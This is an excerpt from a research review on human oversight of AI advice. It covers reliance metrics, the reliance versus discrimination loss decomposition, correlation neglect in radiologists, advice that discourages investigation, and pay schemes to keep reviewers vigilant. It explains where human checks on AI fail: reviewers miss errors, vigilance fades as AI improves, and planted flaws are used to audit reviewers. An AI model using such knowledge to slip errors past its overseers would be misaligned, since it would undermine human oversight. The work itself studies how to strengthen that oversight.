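Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the last two rows with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73% and the team 69%. When classifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI on it. Explanations and confidence scores, which many researchers had hoped would help, made no significant difference on average.

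These averages are not evidence that people follow AI too often. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Where the AI was better, that person could usually have matched it by accepting every recommendation. The teams fell short because people overruled correct recommendations more often than incorrect ones.

The experiments may also have given people little chance to learn when to overrule the AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 had conditions in which participants were shown the correct answers during the task. With explanations but no such feedback, human–AI teams did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the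 estimate was +0.30, though its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain this result.

Several experiments with language models also suggest that people follow good advice too rarely. A 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without access to a language model. Those with access scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access.

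In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026), 162 people with medical training answered licensing-exam questions, read an analysis by one of eight models and then revised their answers. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but the models were right in 65% of the trials. Participants switched to the correct answer in only 36.4% of cases where they were wrong and the model was right, and switched to a wrong answer in 10.3% of cases where they were right and the model was wrong. They lost more accuracy by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice, although Cheng and colleagues emphasise the harmful switches, which matter in medicine.

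*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often people should have followed the AI's advice, using data from 315 online workers who answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with a language model. When workers initially disagreed with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, they followed it 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the model's accuracy on that question. This rule followed GPT-4o in about 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%.

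The comparison is slightly unfair to the workers, because the rule used the model's success rate over as many as 50 attempts at each question, and the workers never saw that rate. But they could read the model's reasoning, which the rule did not use. With a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, the workers did 1.4 points better than the rule, probably because they could notice when the reasoning was poor.

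*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for overreliance. Students answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" assistant always defended the correct answer and an "unhelpful" one always defended the wrong answer. In the fifth, the assistant always disagreed with the student. The table shows how often students then adopted its answer.

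| Fifth question | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Helpful assistant | Unhelpful assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the student had answered correctly and confidently | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the student had answered correctly and confidently | No | 38% | 48% |

The 61% is hard to defend. Someone who started out considering every level of accuracy equally likely, then saw the assistant make four errors in four attempts, would give it a one in six chance of being right next time. The students thought their own answers had about a 60% chance of being right. They could also weigh the assistant's arguments, but true arguments were no more persuasive than false ones.

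The decisions of students who received no feedback are harder to judge. These students knew only that the assistant might sometimes be wrong, so even an ideal agent would have had to infer its reliability from what it wrote. By the standard that Hullman and colleagues apply to experiments, researchers cannot call these decisions flawed. The results are still worrying for oversight, because people who trust an assistant from the start may never discover without feedback that it is unreliable. In the experiment with feedback, students' trust in the unhelpful assistant began fairly high and fell only as they learned of its errors.

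An older experiment found even greater deference among professionals. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct readings from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The experiment shows how much harm misplaced trust can do. But the radiologists had good reason to trust the system after its perfect start, so the experiment doesn't establish how much trust would have been reasonable.

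### Why the usual definition contradicts itself

These studies seem to disagree partly because they measure overreliance differently. *From Text to Trust* (2025) uses the common definitions, in which overreliance is the share of the AI's wrong decisions that people accept, and underreliance is the share of its right decisions that they reject.

Guo and colleagues point out that this definition leads to contradictions. Suppose a code reviewer follows the assistant in 80% of their disagreements, chosen at random. The reviewer is right 87% of the time, compared with 78% working alone and 89% for the assistant alone. Since the assistant does better alone, the reviewer seems to follow it too little. But of the reviewer's 132 errors per 1,000 changes, 93 come from accepting the assistant's mistakes and 39 from rejecting correct advice, so by the usual count the reviewer seems to follow it too much.

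The definition judges advice by how it turned out, which nobody knows when they decide, so even the ideal agent scores badly. The best rule in the code example is to reject a change if either the assistant or the reviewer finds fault with it. Of the assistant's 110 mistakes, the ideal agent follows all 90 false alarms and eight of the 20 missed flaws, so its "overreliance" is 89%. It also rejects 162 sound changes that the assistant correctly passed, so its "underreliance" is 18%.

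*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a narrower definition, which counts only cases where the person's first judgement differs from the AI's advice. Overreliance then means abandoning a correct first judgement for wrong advice, and the opposite error is keeping a wrong judgement despite correct advice. This is an improvement, because someone who agrees with the AI may not be relying on it. But the ideal agent does no better by this measure, even though each of its choices is the best available given the signals. It abandons 72 of the reviewer's 84 correct judgements (86%) and keeps 162 of the 194 wrong ones (84%).

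### How often, and in which cases

Guo and colleagues instead define the reliance level as how often a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own first judgement:

reliance level = P(final decision = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ first judgement)

The appropriate level of reliance is how often the ideal agent follows the assistant when the assistant and the reviewer disagree. In the code example, they disagree about 278 of every 1,000 changes. In 104 of these, the assistant flags a change that the reviewer would accept, and the ideal agent follows the assistant. In the other 174, the assistant passes a change that the reviewer suspects, and the ideal agent rejects it. The ideal agent therefore follows the assistant in 37% of disagreements. A higher rate is overreliance, and a lower rate is underreliance.

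Guo and colleagues measure the error in payoffs because the distance from 37% doesn't show how much harm a reviewer does. Ignoring a flag increases the expected loss by 5.5, while letting a suspected change through on the assistant's advice increases it by only 0.45. Even a reviewer who always picked the best cases to follow would lose an extra 0.30 per change at a level 20 points too low, but only about 0.02 at one 20 points too high.

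To do this, they introduce another ideal agent, which has to follow the AI exactly as often as the overseer does. An analyst can compute its performance in four steps:

1. Find the overseer's reliance level from the cases where the AI and the first judgement differ.
2. For each of those cases, calculate how much better the AI's recommendation is expected to do than the person's judgement, given the signals.
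3. Rank the cases from the largest advantage to the smallest.
4. Follow the AI from the top of the list until the overseer's reliance level is reached, and follow the person in the rest.

This constrained agent makes the best possible use of a given amount of trust. The gap between it and the unconstrained ideal agent is the reliance loss, the cost of following the AI too often or too seldom overall. The gap between the overseer and the constrained agent is the discrimination loss, the cost of following the AI in the wrong cases:

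reliance loss = constrained agent's loss − ideal agent's loss

discrimination loss = overseer's loss − constrained agent's loss

They add up to the overseer's whole shortfall. Guo and colleagues also divide each by the gap between the benchmark and the best-single-source baseline. The values in the table are not divided this way and are in the same units as the code example.

| Reviewer | Reliance level | Loss per change | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
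|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal agent | 37% | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows the assistant | 100% | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Follows it in 80% of disagreements, at random | 80% | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Follows it in 37% of disagreements, at random | 37% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Never follows it | 0% | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0 |

The reviewer who follows the assistant in a random 37% of disagreements trusts it as often as the ideal agent does, so there is no reliance loss. But this reviewer ignores most of the flags that matter and accepts many suspicious changes, which results in a loss of 0.80, nearly twice the benchmark. Always following the assistant would result in a loss of only 0.49.

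Aiming for the appropriate reliance level can therefore do harm, because trusting the assistant less helps only if people can tell when not to follow it. If a manager told the 80% reviewer to trust the assistant less, and the reviewer cut back at random to 37%, the average loss would rise from 0.59 to 0.80. A reviewer who cannot tell which disagreements favour the assistant does best to follow it every time, although the ideal agent follows it in fewer than half.

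*Humans Out of the Loop* (Himmelreich, 2026) argues that people mistake hard cases for easy ones, and so follow the AI least when it would help most. It concludes that decision-makers who know this about themselves should commit in advance to deferring to the AI. In the code example, that commitment would help every reviewer with a loss above 0.49, but no reviewer could then reach 0.412. The commitment also assumes that the AI is trustworthy, which the overseer may be there to check.

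Some evidence shows which cues mislead people. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from AI systems. Explanations that showed a good understanding of the question and coherent reasoning were more likely to accompany correct answers, but surface features such as quotations swayed people. Agreement also misled them. Teams missed only 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct advice overall, but 64.5% when one AI confirmed their wrong answer. In a study described by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, radiologists gave the AI's assessments too little weight on average, yet became less accurate when they saw an uncertain one.

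A team's average reliance level can hide differences between its members. Suppose half the reviewers never follow the assistant, and the other half follow it in 75% of disagreements and choose those cases perfectly. The average level is about 37%, as it should be, but the average loss is 0.72. Guo and colleagues' method correctly attributes this loss to reliance because it holds the constrained agent to each participant's own level. An analyst who used only the team's average would attribute the loss to discrimination, and might train reviewers to tell cases apart, though half already do so perfectly and the others never use the advice.

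### Three older experiments reinterpreted

Guo and colleagues applied the decomposition to the same three experiments they compared with the rational benchmark, all published between 2019 and 2021. In all three, people received advice from statistical models that predicted a label or a probability, not from a language model that could generate arguments for its answer.

In the first, Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with different amounts of AI help. They concluded that people performed better and trusted the AI more as it gave them more information. People did best when they saw both the AI's verdict and its overall accuracy. Lai and Tan measured trust by how often people accepted the AI's verdict, which cannot show whether people trusted it too much.

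The decomposition helps explain the ranking. People who saw the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than people who saw a heatmap of the words behind its verdict, but about the same reliance loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people recognise when the AI was better than they were. That is possible, but the figure was the same for every review, so it could help only by changing how people weighed the AI's verdict against their own confidence.

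In the second experiment, on law-school admission questions, Bansal and colleagues found that explaining the AI's answers did not improve the teams' performance. Explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right but lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the researchers suspected that explanations caused overreliance.

Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than the ideal agent would have, with or without explanations. Following it too often hurt their performance very little, since the constrained agent, which followed the AI just as often, performed almost as well as the unconstrained one. Most of the shortfall came from discrimination loss, because participants followed the AI on the wrong questions.

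Trusting the AI somewhat too much often does little harm. The ideal agent works down its ranked list of disagreements and stops following the AI once the AI no longer has an advantage. If the signals are finely graded, the AI and the person are about equally likely to be right just past that point, so following the AI in a few more cases makes little difference. A warning to trust the AI less would therefore have barely helped participants on the law-school questions. They needed help telling the AI's good answers from its bad ones. For this, Guo and colleagues propose explanations that show how the AI's answers relate to the truth, instead of only how the AI reached them.

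In the rearrest study, Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference between people who saw the AI's advice immediately and people who made their own prediction first. Guo and colleagues found that predicting first reduced people's reliance loss by bringing them closer to the appropriate reliance level, but slightly increased their discrimination loss. Predicting first may therefore have improved how often people followed the AI without helping them decide when to follow it.

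This result is less secure than the others. In their repeat of the analysis with grouped signals, Guo and colleagues report the lower reliance loss for the people who saw the advice immediately. The large discrimination loss in the law-school experiment appears in both versions of the analysis.

### Finding the cause of a bad decision

Discrimination loss shows that a reviewer follows the assistant in the wrong cases, but not why. Guo and colleagues note that a person may misjudge either the AI's chance of being right or their own. The second error seems common. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), 246 people used AI to solve 20 law-school admission problems. They scored three points above the norm for people without AI, but overestimated their scores by four points.

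Hullman and colleagues give a more detailed list, based on the steps by which an ideal agent reaches a decision. A person can start with wrong beliefs about how common each state is (prior loss), misread the signal (receiver loss), combine it badly with those beliefs (updating loss), or choose the wrong action given the updated beliefs (optimisation loss). The table gives an example of each for a code reviewer who does everything else perfectly, with the benchmark still at 0.41.

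| Source of loss | What the reviewer does | Loss per change | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | Believes that 1% of changes are flawed, instead of 10% | 1.06 | The reviewer's estimate of the base rate before seeing any changes |
| Receiver | Overlooks a quarter of the flags | 0.55 | Whether the reviewer can report what the assistant showed |
| Updating | Forgets the base rate and treats flawed and sound changes as equally common | 0.90 | The stated probability of a flaw, compared with Bayes' rule |
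| Optimisation | Rejects only when a flaw is more likely than not | 1.06 | The decision, compared with the stated probability |

The prior and optimisation errors lead to identical decisions, because both reviewers reject a change only if it is both flagged and suspicious. Asking each reviewer for the probability of a flaw distinguishes the two errors. When a change is flagged but not suspicious, the reviewer with the wrong prior reports a 3.9% chance of a flaw and accepts the change, which would be correct if that figure were right. The other reviewer correctly reports 31% but still accepts it.

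The first reviewer only needs to be told that 10% of changes are flawed. The second already knows this and needs to understand that a missed flaw is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, or the team could apply the threshold to the second reviewer's probabilities automatically. A reviewer who overlooks flags needs a clearer display, while one who combines the evidence badly might need to see the combined probability or practice on past changes with known outcomes.

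These four losses don't correspond neatly to reliance and discrimination loss. Suppose a reviewer believes that 2% of changes are flawed and reasons perfectly from that belief. They follow the assistant in every disagreement, and the whole shortfall of 0.08 is reliance loss. If they instead believe that the figure is 1%, they ignore the flags on changes they don't suspect but still accept the suspicious changes that the assistant passes. The shortfall is then 0.65, and about 95% of it is discrimination loss. Both shortfalls come from a wrong belief about the base rate, and correcting that belief would remove both. A large discrimination loss therefore doesn't prove that people need better explanations, because they may only need to know the base rate.

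To measure all four losses, a study would have to ask each reviewer what they believe the base rate and error rates are, what they saw, what probability they assign and what they decide. The analyst could then start with the ideal agent and replace its prior, the information it receives, its probability and its action with the reviewer's, one after another. The change in performance at each step would be the loss from that source.

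Hullman and colleagues present the list as a way to think about losses, and say researchers still need to establish when they can estimate each one. Errors can cancel out. A reviewer who believes that only 1% of changes are flawed, but rejects any change they think has more than a 0.5% chance of a flaw, makes the same decisions as the ideal agent. Correcting only the threshold would raise this reviewer's loss from 0.41 to 1.06. Misunderstanding the task can add to any of the four losses. The extra questions can too, if answering them changes how people decide.

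Wu and colleagues, cited by Hullman and colleagues, separate some of the losses with less information. They compare people's performance with that of an agent who sees only their responses but knows how these relate to the truth. If the agent does much better, people took in useful information but acted on it badly, and if it does little better, they may never have taken the information in. In the code example, an ideal agent given only the unaided reviewer's verdicts would reduce the loss from 0.98 to 0.90. The difference of 0.08 is the loss from acting badly on a useful suspicion.

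### Where the method is weak

To measure reliance, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without the AI. Guo and colleagues therefore assume that people form their own judgement before they see the AI's advice, then consult the advice before making a final decision. Few reviewers work this way. If the assistant has already flagged a change when the reviewer first sees it, and the reviewer rejects it, nobody can tell whether the reviewer followed the assistant or would have rejected the change anyway.

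Asking for a first judgement also affects the decision that researchers want to measure. It makes people think before they see the advice, and they may then be reluctant to change their minds. The extra step takes time, which could cancel much of the benefit of having an assistant. A company could ask for first judgements on a random sample of changes and use them to estimate reliance, but the estimates might not apply to changes where reviewers saw the flag first.

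Even with a first judgement, the reliance level leaves out cases where the AI and the person agree. In the code example, both are wrong on 26 of every 1,000 changes, including eight flaws that neither notices. All the cases where they agree account for 0.178 of the benchmark loss of 0.412. An assistant that made reviewers less likely to question a judgement it shared could do harm without changing their reliance level.

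The appropriate level is also hard to estimate when every case is unique. The ideal agent under the plug-in estimate then follows the AI in exactly those disagreements where the AI turned out to be right. For code review, that would be 194 of 278 disagreements, or 70%, instead of 37%. A reviewer who followed the assistant in half of them would seem to trust it too little, even though the real ideal agent follows it less often. Grouping the signals reduces this problem, but the estimated level then depends on how they are grouped.

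Finally, the definition applies only when the person must choose between their own first answer and the AI's. It doesn't fit estimates on a continuous scale, such as a house price, where people often settle on a figure between the two. Kong and colleagues address this by estimating how much weight people give the AI's evidence and how well they allow for its overlap with their own, which they link to reliance and discrimination loss respectively. The definition also doesn't fit assistance that gives no single recommendation, such as a list of possible problems or a debate between two AI systems. The benchmark still applies to the overseer's decisions in these cases, but an analyst would have to explain the shortfall using the overseer's beliefs instead of a reliance level.

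## Can accurate advice make decisions worse?

Accurate advice can make human overseers' decisions worse, even when nobody means to mislead them. They may double-count evidence they already had, or stop looking for evidence they still need. An ideal agent would never do worse on average by seeing an assistant's advice, because it could ignore anything that didn't help.

### Why free information never hurts an ideal agent

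In 1967, I. J. Good published the best-known proof that free information cannot hurt an ideal agent. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds forerunners in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

The argument is short. Someone who must act without the information picks one action for every case. Someone who waits for the information can still take that action whatever they learn, and can switch whenever another action looks better. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the mathematical reason, which is that the maximum of an average never exceeds the average of the maxima. For losses, the inequality is

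min over *a* of Σ P(*v*) E[loss(*a*, *s*) | *v*] ≥ Σ P(*v*) min over *a* of E[loss(*a*, *s*) | *v*]

In the code example, rejecting all 1,000 changes gives a loss of 900, with 90 from the flagged changes and 810 from the others. A reviewer who waits for the flags can reject the flagged changes and accept the rest, which cuts the loss on the rest from 810 to 400.

The theorem assumes that obtaining and taking in the information takes no money or effort, and that learning it doesn't change what each action leads to. The philosopher Brian Skyrms points out that the person must also be certain to update by Bayes' rule and then to choose the best action. He imagines two people who have no reason to want the information: a prisoner whose captor is about to make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, and a "compulsive loser" who draws the right conclusion and then picks the worst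 action.

The theorem also requires the person to have definite probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it does not hold for people with imprecise beliefs, such as a reviewer who can say only that the chance of a flaw is between 2% and 30%. However, Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends it to people who are unsure exactly what they observed.

### Counting the same evidence twice

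Suppose the reviewer finds a change suspicious, which raises the chance of a flaw from 10% to 25%, and an assistant then calls it suspicious too. If the assistant has only repeated the same clue, the chance is still 25%. But a reviewer who treats the warning as independent evidence counts the clue twice. Counting it once triples the odds of a flaw from 1:9 to 1:3, and counting it again triples them to 1:1, so the reviewer believes the chance is 50%.

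Whether this does harm depends on the stakes. Suppose the loss is only 2 for a missed flaw and 1 for a needless rejection, so rejecting is better when the chance of a flaw is above one in three. At a 25% chance, the expected loss is 0.50 for accepting and 0.75 for rejecting. The reviewer would have accepted the change without the assistant but now rejects it, and loses an extra 0.25 on average on each such change.

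At the usual stakes, where a missed flaw loses 20, the reviewer would reject a suspicious change anyway, so counting the warning twice makes no difference. False reassurance, however, can change the decision. A change that looks clean to the reviewer still has a 5.3% chance of a flaw, which is slightly too risky to accept. If an assistant that only echoes the reviewer also finds nothing wrong, and the reviewer counts this as a second opinion, the reviewer's estimate falls to 2.7% and the reviewer accepts the change. The average loss per change rises from 0.90 to 0.98, even though the assistant is exactly as accurate as the reviewer.

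Treating correlated evidence as independent is a mistake economists call correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives an example of how large the error can be. A disease affects 0.1% of patients, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise false alarms for 1% of healthy patients. One positive result means a 6.5% chance of disease, and two independent positive results mean an 83% chance. If the AI only repeats what the doctor saw, the chance after two positive results is still 6.5%, but a doctor who treats them as independent would put it at 83%.

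The framework divides the effect of AI advice into two parts:

benefit of the advice = marginal value of the AI's information − behavioural penalty

The marginal value is the AI's complementary value measured against everything the person knows, instead of only their decisions. It is never negative. The penalty is how much worse the person's decisions are than the ideal agent's when both have the same information. Advice does harm when the penalty exceeds the marginal value. An assistant that only repeats the person's own views has a marginal value of zero, so any misuse of it makes the person worse off.

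For estimates scored by squared error, the penalty is the average squared difference between the person's estimate and the ideal one. This difference is uncorrelated with the ideal agent's error, so the person's average squared error equals the ideal agent's plus the penalty. The formula also assumes that people working alone make the best use of their own information. If they don't, the AI may help by correcting how they use what they already know, as seems to have happened in the house-price experiment.

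To find out which part is larger, the framework models overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. It imagines a large pool of equally useful clues about some unknown quantity. The person averages some of the clues and the AI averages some, with a few in both sets. The person knows how precise each average is but wrongly treats the two as independent. Their expected squared error is then

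1/*T* + 2λτ/*T*²

where λ is the overlap, τ is the precision of the AI's signal (one divided by the variance of its error), and *T* is the total precision of the prior, the person's signal and the AI's signal. The first term is the error there would be if the signals really were independent, and the second is the extra error due to overlap.

This error follows one of three patterns when compared with the errors the person and the AI make when each works alone. The table shows one example of each, for a person whose own evidence is as precise as the prior. The numbers are the AI's precision as a multiple of the person's.

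| Overlap | Person alone does best | Person with AI does best | AI alone does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (45%) | Never | Below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| Intermediate (67%) | Below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| High (85%) | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

A weak AI helps only if more than half of its evidence is new to the person. When their evidence overlaps by 50% to 75%, a weak AI makes the person's estimates worse, while a stronger one improves them. When the overlap is above 75%, the person and the AI together never do better than the better of the two would alone.

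In all three patterns, a strong enough AI does best alone. The person still has something to add, but the harm from double-counting outweighs it. An ideal agent in the person's place would never do worse than the AI. Training people to allow for overlap would therefore keep them worth consulting alongside stronger AIs.

A more capable AI doesn't necessarily overlap less with what the person already knows. If it draws more clues at random from the same pool, the share the person already knows stays about the same. Giving it a different kind of evidence, such as by letting a code assistant run the tests, could lower that share.

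### Radiologists who saw an AI's predictions

These results are theorems about a hypothetical person who makes one specific mistake. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested for that mistake in 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients, stated the probability of each abnormality, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The four conditions varied whether they saw an AI's predicted probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The AI used only the X-ray.

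Most of the radiologists saw each patient once, but 68 judged the same patients both with and without the AI. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of its predictions with a radiologist's judgement would have been more accurate than 86% of them. Seeing the predictions moved the radiologists' probability estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

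Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Seeing the AI's predictions helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and hurt when the probability it predicted was in the middle of the range. An ideal agent would not have done worse with the predictions than without them in either situation.

To explain the harm, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combined the evidence:

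log-odds of the stated probability = *b* × evidence from the AI + *d* × log-odds of the unaided judgement

An ideal agent would have *b* = *d* = 1 and would count only the evidence that the AI adds to its own. In the best-fitting version, *b* was 0.26, *d* was 0.88, and the radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of theirs. They therefore gave the AI too little weight and also failed to allow for the overlap between its evidence and their own.

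Giving the AI too little weight could not have caused the harm by itself, because a radiologist who makes only that mistake still adjusts their estimate in the right direction, just not far enough. Ignoring the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own can make them adjust it in the wrong direction. Suppose an abnormality is present in 10% of patients, and a radiologist who sees a worrying shadow puts the chance at 60%. The AI, assessing the same shadow, reports 30%. That report may be evidence against the abnormality, because an AI that saw this shadow would normally report a higher figure if the abnormality were present. A radiologist who treats the report as independent evidence would instead count it in favor of the diagnosis, because 30% is well above the usual rate of 10%.

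In the experiment, the two readings of the AI's prediction pointed in opposite directions for 22.5% of judgements. In these cases, seeing the prediction increased the average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1%, the naive reading pointed in the right direction without overstating the evidence, and the average error fell by 0.095.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, given how radiologists actually behave. If missing an abnormality is harmful enough, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's predictions, and the AI should decide the rest alone. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, they should see the predictions in many more cases.

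The random assignment provides strong evidence that predictions from a good AI can make experts worse on some cases. The evidence for why this happens is weaker. Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister the model-fitting, and they say that radiologists who misunderstand the AI could behave like radiologists who reason badly. The training included figures on the AI's accuracy and 50 example X-rays with its predictions, but radiologists would have learned little from this about how often they and the AI would be wrong on the same cases. By Hullman and colleagues' standard, some of the shortfall may therefore reflect missing information. The AI also gave only probabilities, and the researchers leave open whether the results apply to generative AI, which can give reasons.

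### When advice stops people from looking further

Even overseers who reason perfectly can make worse decisions after accurate advice if investigating further takes effort. *Does AI Help or Harm?* models a perfect reasoner who receives AI advice without effort, chooses how much more to investigate, and then acts. This person maximizes the expected payoff minus the effort of investigating, which depends on how much the investigation is expected to reduce their uncertainty.

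If there are only two possible states, such as flawed and sound, advice never lowers the expected quality of the final decision. For example, a reviewer might read a change until the chance of a flaw falls below 2% or rises above 20%, when further reading is no longer worth the effort. These thresholds don't depend on the reviewer's initial estimate. If the assistant's advice leaves the chance at 10%, the reviewer reads on until it reaches one of the thresholds. If the advice lowers it to 1%, the reviewer stops at once, but is already surer than reading would have made them.

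A reviewer of this kind might read less after the assistant passes a change, and so benefit less from their own suspicion, but would not make worse decisions than without the assistant. This guarantee covers only the payoffs the reviewer cares about, so the company's results could still get worse if a missed flaw harms the company more than the reviewer.

With three states, advice can make decisions worse even when they are judged by the person's own payoffs. In the paper's example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient whose condition is mild, severe, or made worse by treatment. Not treating always has a payoff of 0.

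| Condition | Share of patients | Payoff from treating | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 30% | 1 | 44% | 0% |
| Made worse by treatment | 60% | −3 | 1.4% | 0% |
| Severe | 10% | 3 | 86% | 100% |

Without AI, the doctor runs tests and treats the patients who seem likely to benefit. The expected payoff of these decisions is 0.364 per patient. Subtracting 0.244 for the effort of testing leaves a payoff after effort of 0.120.

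Now an AI identifies every severe case without error, and the doctor treats those patients immediately. Each remaining patient has a one-third chance of a mild condition and a two-thirds chance of the condition that treatment makes worse. Before the AI arrived, tests were worth running because they could also find severe cases. Tests could still pick out the mild cases, but the small payoff from treating them doesn't justify the cost of testing. The doctor therefore stops testing and treats nobody else.

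The expected payoff of the decisions falls 17.6%, to 0.10 × 3 = 0.300. Treating the severe cases that the doctor used to miss adds 0.043, and no longer treating the wrong patients adds 0.026, but leaving all the mild cases untreated subtracts 0.133. Since the doctor no longer runs tests, the payoff after subtracting effort rises from 0.120 to 0.300.

The doctor is better off with the AI, and the patients are worse off on average. Anyone evaluating oversight should look first at decision quality, because people harmed by a bad decision gain nothing from the time the overseer saved. The payoff after effort matters to an organisation deciding how to use its staff. For example, doctors might use the saved time to help other patients, and that benefit could exceed the loss. A study should therefore report decision quality and effort separately. *Does AI Help or Harm?* recommends recording how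 often people order further tests, review records or check the AI's answer, as well as their final decisions.

Something similar could happen in code review if security holes did more damage than ordinary bugs. An assistant that found every security hole might leave the reviewer with too little reason to read the rest, so ordinary bugs would get through. An analyst who combined both kinds of flaw into one state, as the simple code example does, would miss this possibility.

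More informative advice doesn't always improve decisions. Whenever a signal can make decisions worse, there is a series of increasingly informative signals along which decision quality first falls and then rises. Perfect information would leave the overseer nothing to investigate, but a smaller improvement may reduce the overseer's own investigation by more than it makes up for.

### The cost of staying vigilant

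As AI improves, companies also have to pay reviewers more to make checking its work worthwhile. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on this problem, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Reviewers paid for correct decisions already have little reason to check, and that reason weakens as the AI's errors become rarer.

Yin, Su and Li prove a general version of this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026). In their model, an AI errs with probability *p*, and a person who tries harder is more likely to catch the error. If pay is proportional to the number of correct results, the expected pay needed to sustain any given effort grows at least as fast as 1/*p* as *p* falls. More complicated rules based only on accuracy may slow this growth, but the pay still rises without limit as errors become rarer.

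Suppose reading a code change costs the reviewer 50 cents' worth of effort and catches 60% of flaws, with no false alarms. If a fraction *p* of changes are flawed and the reviewer gets a bonus of *R* for each correct result, reading earns an extra 0.6 × *p* × *R* on average. *R* must therefore be at least $0.50/(0.6*p*) for reading to be worth the effort.

| Changes with a flaw | Bonus needed per correct result |
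|---|---|
| 10% | $8.33 |
| 1% | $83.33 |
| 0.1% | $833.33 |

The company would pay this bonus for almost every change, since almost every change is sound. The theorems assume that the company cannot fine reviewers. Fines could keep the average cost down, but at the lowest error rate a reviewer would have to lose about $833 for each missed flaw.

Yin and colleagues propose planting known flaws and paying reviewers a bonus only for catching those. If 5% of changes contained a planted flaw, a bonus of $16.67 per catch would make reading worthwhile. The bonuses would cost the company about 50 cents per change, however rare the AI's own errors became. The scheme depends on reviewers being unable to tell planted flaws from real ones. Otherwise they could learn to spot the planted ones, collect the bonus and miss the rest.

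Bastani and Cachon also find that an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others is easier to oversee than a uniformly reliable one, because people know where to direct their attention.

### Evidence that people look less carefully

The results about effortful attention and pay are theorems that assume people weigh effort against reward rationally. The evidence that real people behave this way is weaker than the evidence for double-counting. In Anthropic's test of its coding agent, people who had already seen many requests were less likely than average to refuse the dangerous command. The vigilance argument predicts this, but boredom or habit would produce the same result.

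*Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's account of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 recruiters assessed 44 job applications. According to Mollick, recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a poorer AI or none. This result would be the closest match to the theory, but the account is secondhand and therefore weak support.

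*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people with AI advice were less willing to withhold judgement, even when the advice was wrong and they had a reason to be accurate. Someone who no longer feels unsure may also see no need to investigate, although the finding is about admitting uncertainty, not searching for evidence.

In the radiology experiment, radiologists spent about 4% longer on each patient when they saw the AI's predictions. There was no sign that they looked less carefully, so the harm probably came from how they combined the evidence.

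## Has AI help improved human judgement in oversight experiments?

Most oversight experiments compare people who have AI help with people who have none, and the help often improves accuracy. But in many of these experiments, people would have done even better by always accepting the AI's answer. A study should therefore also compare assisted people with this policy, called deference. In the code example, the assistant's help cuts the reviewer's loss from 0.98 to 0.60, but deference would have cut it to 0.49.

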